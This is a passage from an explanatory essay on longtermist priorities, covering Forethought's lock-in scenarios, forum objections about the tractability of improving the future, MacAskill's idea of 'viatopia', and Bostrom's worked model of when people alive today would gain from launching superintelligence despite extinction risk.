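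Forethought also doubts that all effects on the future fade. It thinks lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and describes two ways it could happen. First, governments could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task people can, to enforce a constitution indefinitely. This could work because digital officials can copy themselves exactly, store backups, and check their current aims against the originals. Second, if a group that holds a star system can defend it even against a much stronger attacker, the first division of territory in space might last as long as anyone remains to hold it.

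Earlier and smaller events could then have permanent effects. A dictator might take power in a coup, use the first ten years to secure another twenty, and still be in charge when AGI makes the regime permanent. Preventing the coup would have changed the whole future, even though its effects seemed limited at the time to one country and one decade.

Lock-in threatens people who want to keep options open, but it also gives anyone who can influence what becomes permanent a chance to improve the future. Forethought suggests delaying some decisions, for example by requiring governments to renew treaties on the rights of digital minds, or by temporarily banning claims to territory in space. It also suggests improving the decisions that can't wait, perhaps by making sure that no single country or company controls AGI, or by encouraging moral debate before anything becomes irreversible.

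### Can anyone do it?

The most common objection in Tremlett's thread was practical. The user Buck thought that improving good futures was "probably higher importance, but much less tractable". Mjreard agreed that the first and last percentage points of possible value matter equally, but thought extinction was one of the very few things with lasting consequences that we can affect. NickLaing expected the effects of any attempt to steer politics or economics to be almost meaningless within 20 years, and asked for an example from 20 years ago that still mattered.

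His doubt is serious because a reform's effect may decay over time. If the effect halves every five years, a sixteenth remains after 20 years and about a millionth after a century. Such a reform will matter to the far future only if lock-in comes soon enough to preserve its effect.

MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest argument against his position. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these differences roughly cancel out. It also puts the scale of the problem of non-flourishing at about 100 times that of non-survival. Taken literally, these figures favour flourishing by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Yet Forethought concludes only that the two kinds of work are at least roughly comparable, which suggests it doesn't trust the figures much.

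Work to improve the future might be hard. A foundation worried about pandemics can stockpile protective equipment or build bunkers without anyone else's agreement, but rules for digital minds or distant stars need laws and probably treaties, and some people would be worse off under them. Early research could also prove irrelevant, because many of these questions will arise late, when AI systems may be doing most of the thinking. Or AGI could arrive before the research produces anything.

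Forethought notes that work on AI takeover looked hopeless about a decade ago, when there were almost no organisations to fund or join, but that research and new institutions changed this. People could now start on small versions of the later problems, such as deciding which values to give current AI systems or who may mine asteroids. Forethought also argues that one problem is rarely more than about a hundred times harder than another unless it is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine.

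That argument is about how far effort moves us towards a goal, and it is weaker if we don't know which direction is better. Suppose a reform is 55 per cent likely to improve the future by one unit and 45 per cent likely to make it worse by one. Its expected benefit is only a tenth of what it would be if we were sure of the direction, however easy the reform is to pass.

The comments on MacAskill's post show how this can happen. One commenter argued that survival might be bad, because animals or digital minds might suffer, whereas promoting flourishing is much more reliably good. Another replied that particular projects are seldom so reliable. For example, they said, giving digital minds rights might protect them from harm, but digital minds could soon outnumber us so heavily that humans would lose power. The first commenter thought a world of happy digital minds might be flourishing, and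 quoted the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who had said he would side with invading aliens if they could be happier on Earth than we are. A third commenter found that chilling. MacAskill accepted that any particular attempt to promote flourishing might not be robustly good.

So people who set out to improve the future may make their own mistakes permanent. MacAskill describes Cockaigne, a land imagined by medieval Europeans where everyone stayed young and could have as much food and sex as they liked. He thinks medieval peasants would see today's rich countries as something like Cockaigne, though these countries are very far from perfect. If those peasants had been able to settle the future permanently, they might have made sure we had plenty to eat but not given us the right to vote.

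MacAskill agrees that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. His aim is "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks such a state would probably have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, a wide range of possible futures, and careful ways to make major decisions.

This is close to niplav's point that work on the future which avoids lock-in is much like preventing extinction. Low existential risk is part of viatopia, and several of Forethought's proposals are meant to prevent or postpone something irreversible. Their purpose is closer to niplav's than to that of someone planning a perfect society.

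But preventing lock-in isn't the same as preventing extinction. A ban on claiming other planets might do nothing to prevent extinction, and the world government in Forethought's example would save humanity from terrorists by creating a lock-in. niplav's argument is strongest if "extinction" covers everything that would leave the future almost worthless. Under MacAskill's definition, preventing most such outcomes counts as working on survival, but preventing a stable dictatorship worth, say, 5 per cent of the best future counts as working on flourishing.

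The ratio also depends on what counts as extinction. Tremlett's thread counted only the end of all intelligent life from Earth, and Moorhouse put the chance of that this century at well below 1 per cent. At S = 99 per cent and F = 10 per cent, the ratio is 891. Much of the increase comes from no longer counting AI takeover as a failure to survive, which doesn't change how much good it would do to prevent one.

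### Risking extinction for people alive now

A longer, better life for people already alive might also be worth some risk to survival. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom gave utilitarians a reason to accept very long delays for the sake of safety. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counts only the interests of existing people, and finds that they should often accept a high risk of extinction to get superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) reasonably soon.

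He compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually. On average, people have about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could develop treatments that keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

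(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97 per cent. If the treatments would add only 20 years, the threshold is one in three.

The total view gives a very different result. If eight billion people each gained 1,360 years, that would equal about 140 billion lives of 80 years. Suppose humanity would have ten quadrillion more good lives if it avoided extinction. Any extinction risk from the treatments above roughly 1 in 74,000 would then outweigh their benefit.

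These calculations treat the choice as now or never, but waiting might make the launch safer. Bostrom's simplest timing model gives the best delay in years as

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of catastrophe if we launch today, and r is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The annual death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the expression inside the square brackets is 1 or less, we should launch at once.

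Suppose p is 50 per cent. If the risk falls by 1 per cent of its current level each year, people alive now do best to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk too slowly. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, they should wait about nine years. If it falls by half every year, they should wait only about four, because most of the risk will be gone by then.

Bostrom argues that prioritarians should generally want superintelligence sooner, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. The conclusion could reverse for someone who thinks life beyond about 70 adds little, because the young would then have much to lose and the old little to gain. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks it confuses age itself with the illness and loneliness that often come with it.

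He doesn't present this as a complete case for speed. According to a preface to the online version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned to consider the question from an impersonal point of view too, but set that aside. His models lead him to think that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause before using it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military programmes or become permanent.

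In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought the calculation assumed away almost every moral and practical problem, but expected people to quote it in support of going faster anyway. The reply was that a person-affecting view is worth examining even if it is incorrect, because it might be part of a better view or one group in a moral parliament.

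The same commenter pointed out that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Those wishes lower the threshold, though perhaps less than one might expect. Suppose someone cares about humanity's continuing as much as they would care about 1,400 extra years of their own life. They gain from the launch if

(1 − x) × (1,400 + 1,400) > 40 + 1,400,

so they should still accept a risk of up to about 49 per cent. To refuse a risk of 10 per cent, they would have to care about humanity's future as much as about 12,200 more years of life for themselves.
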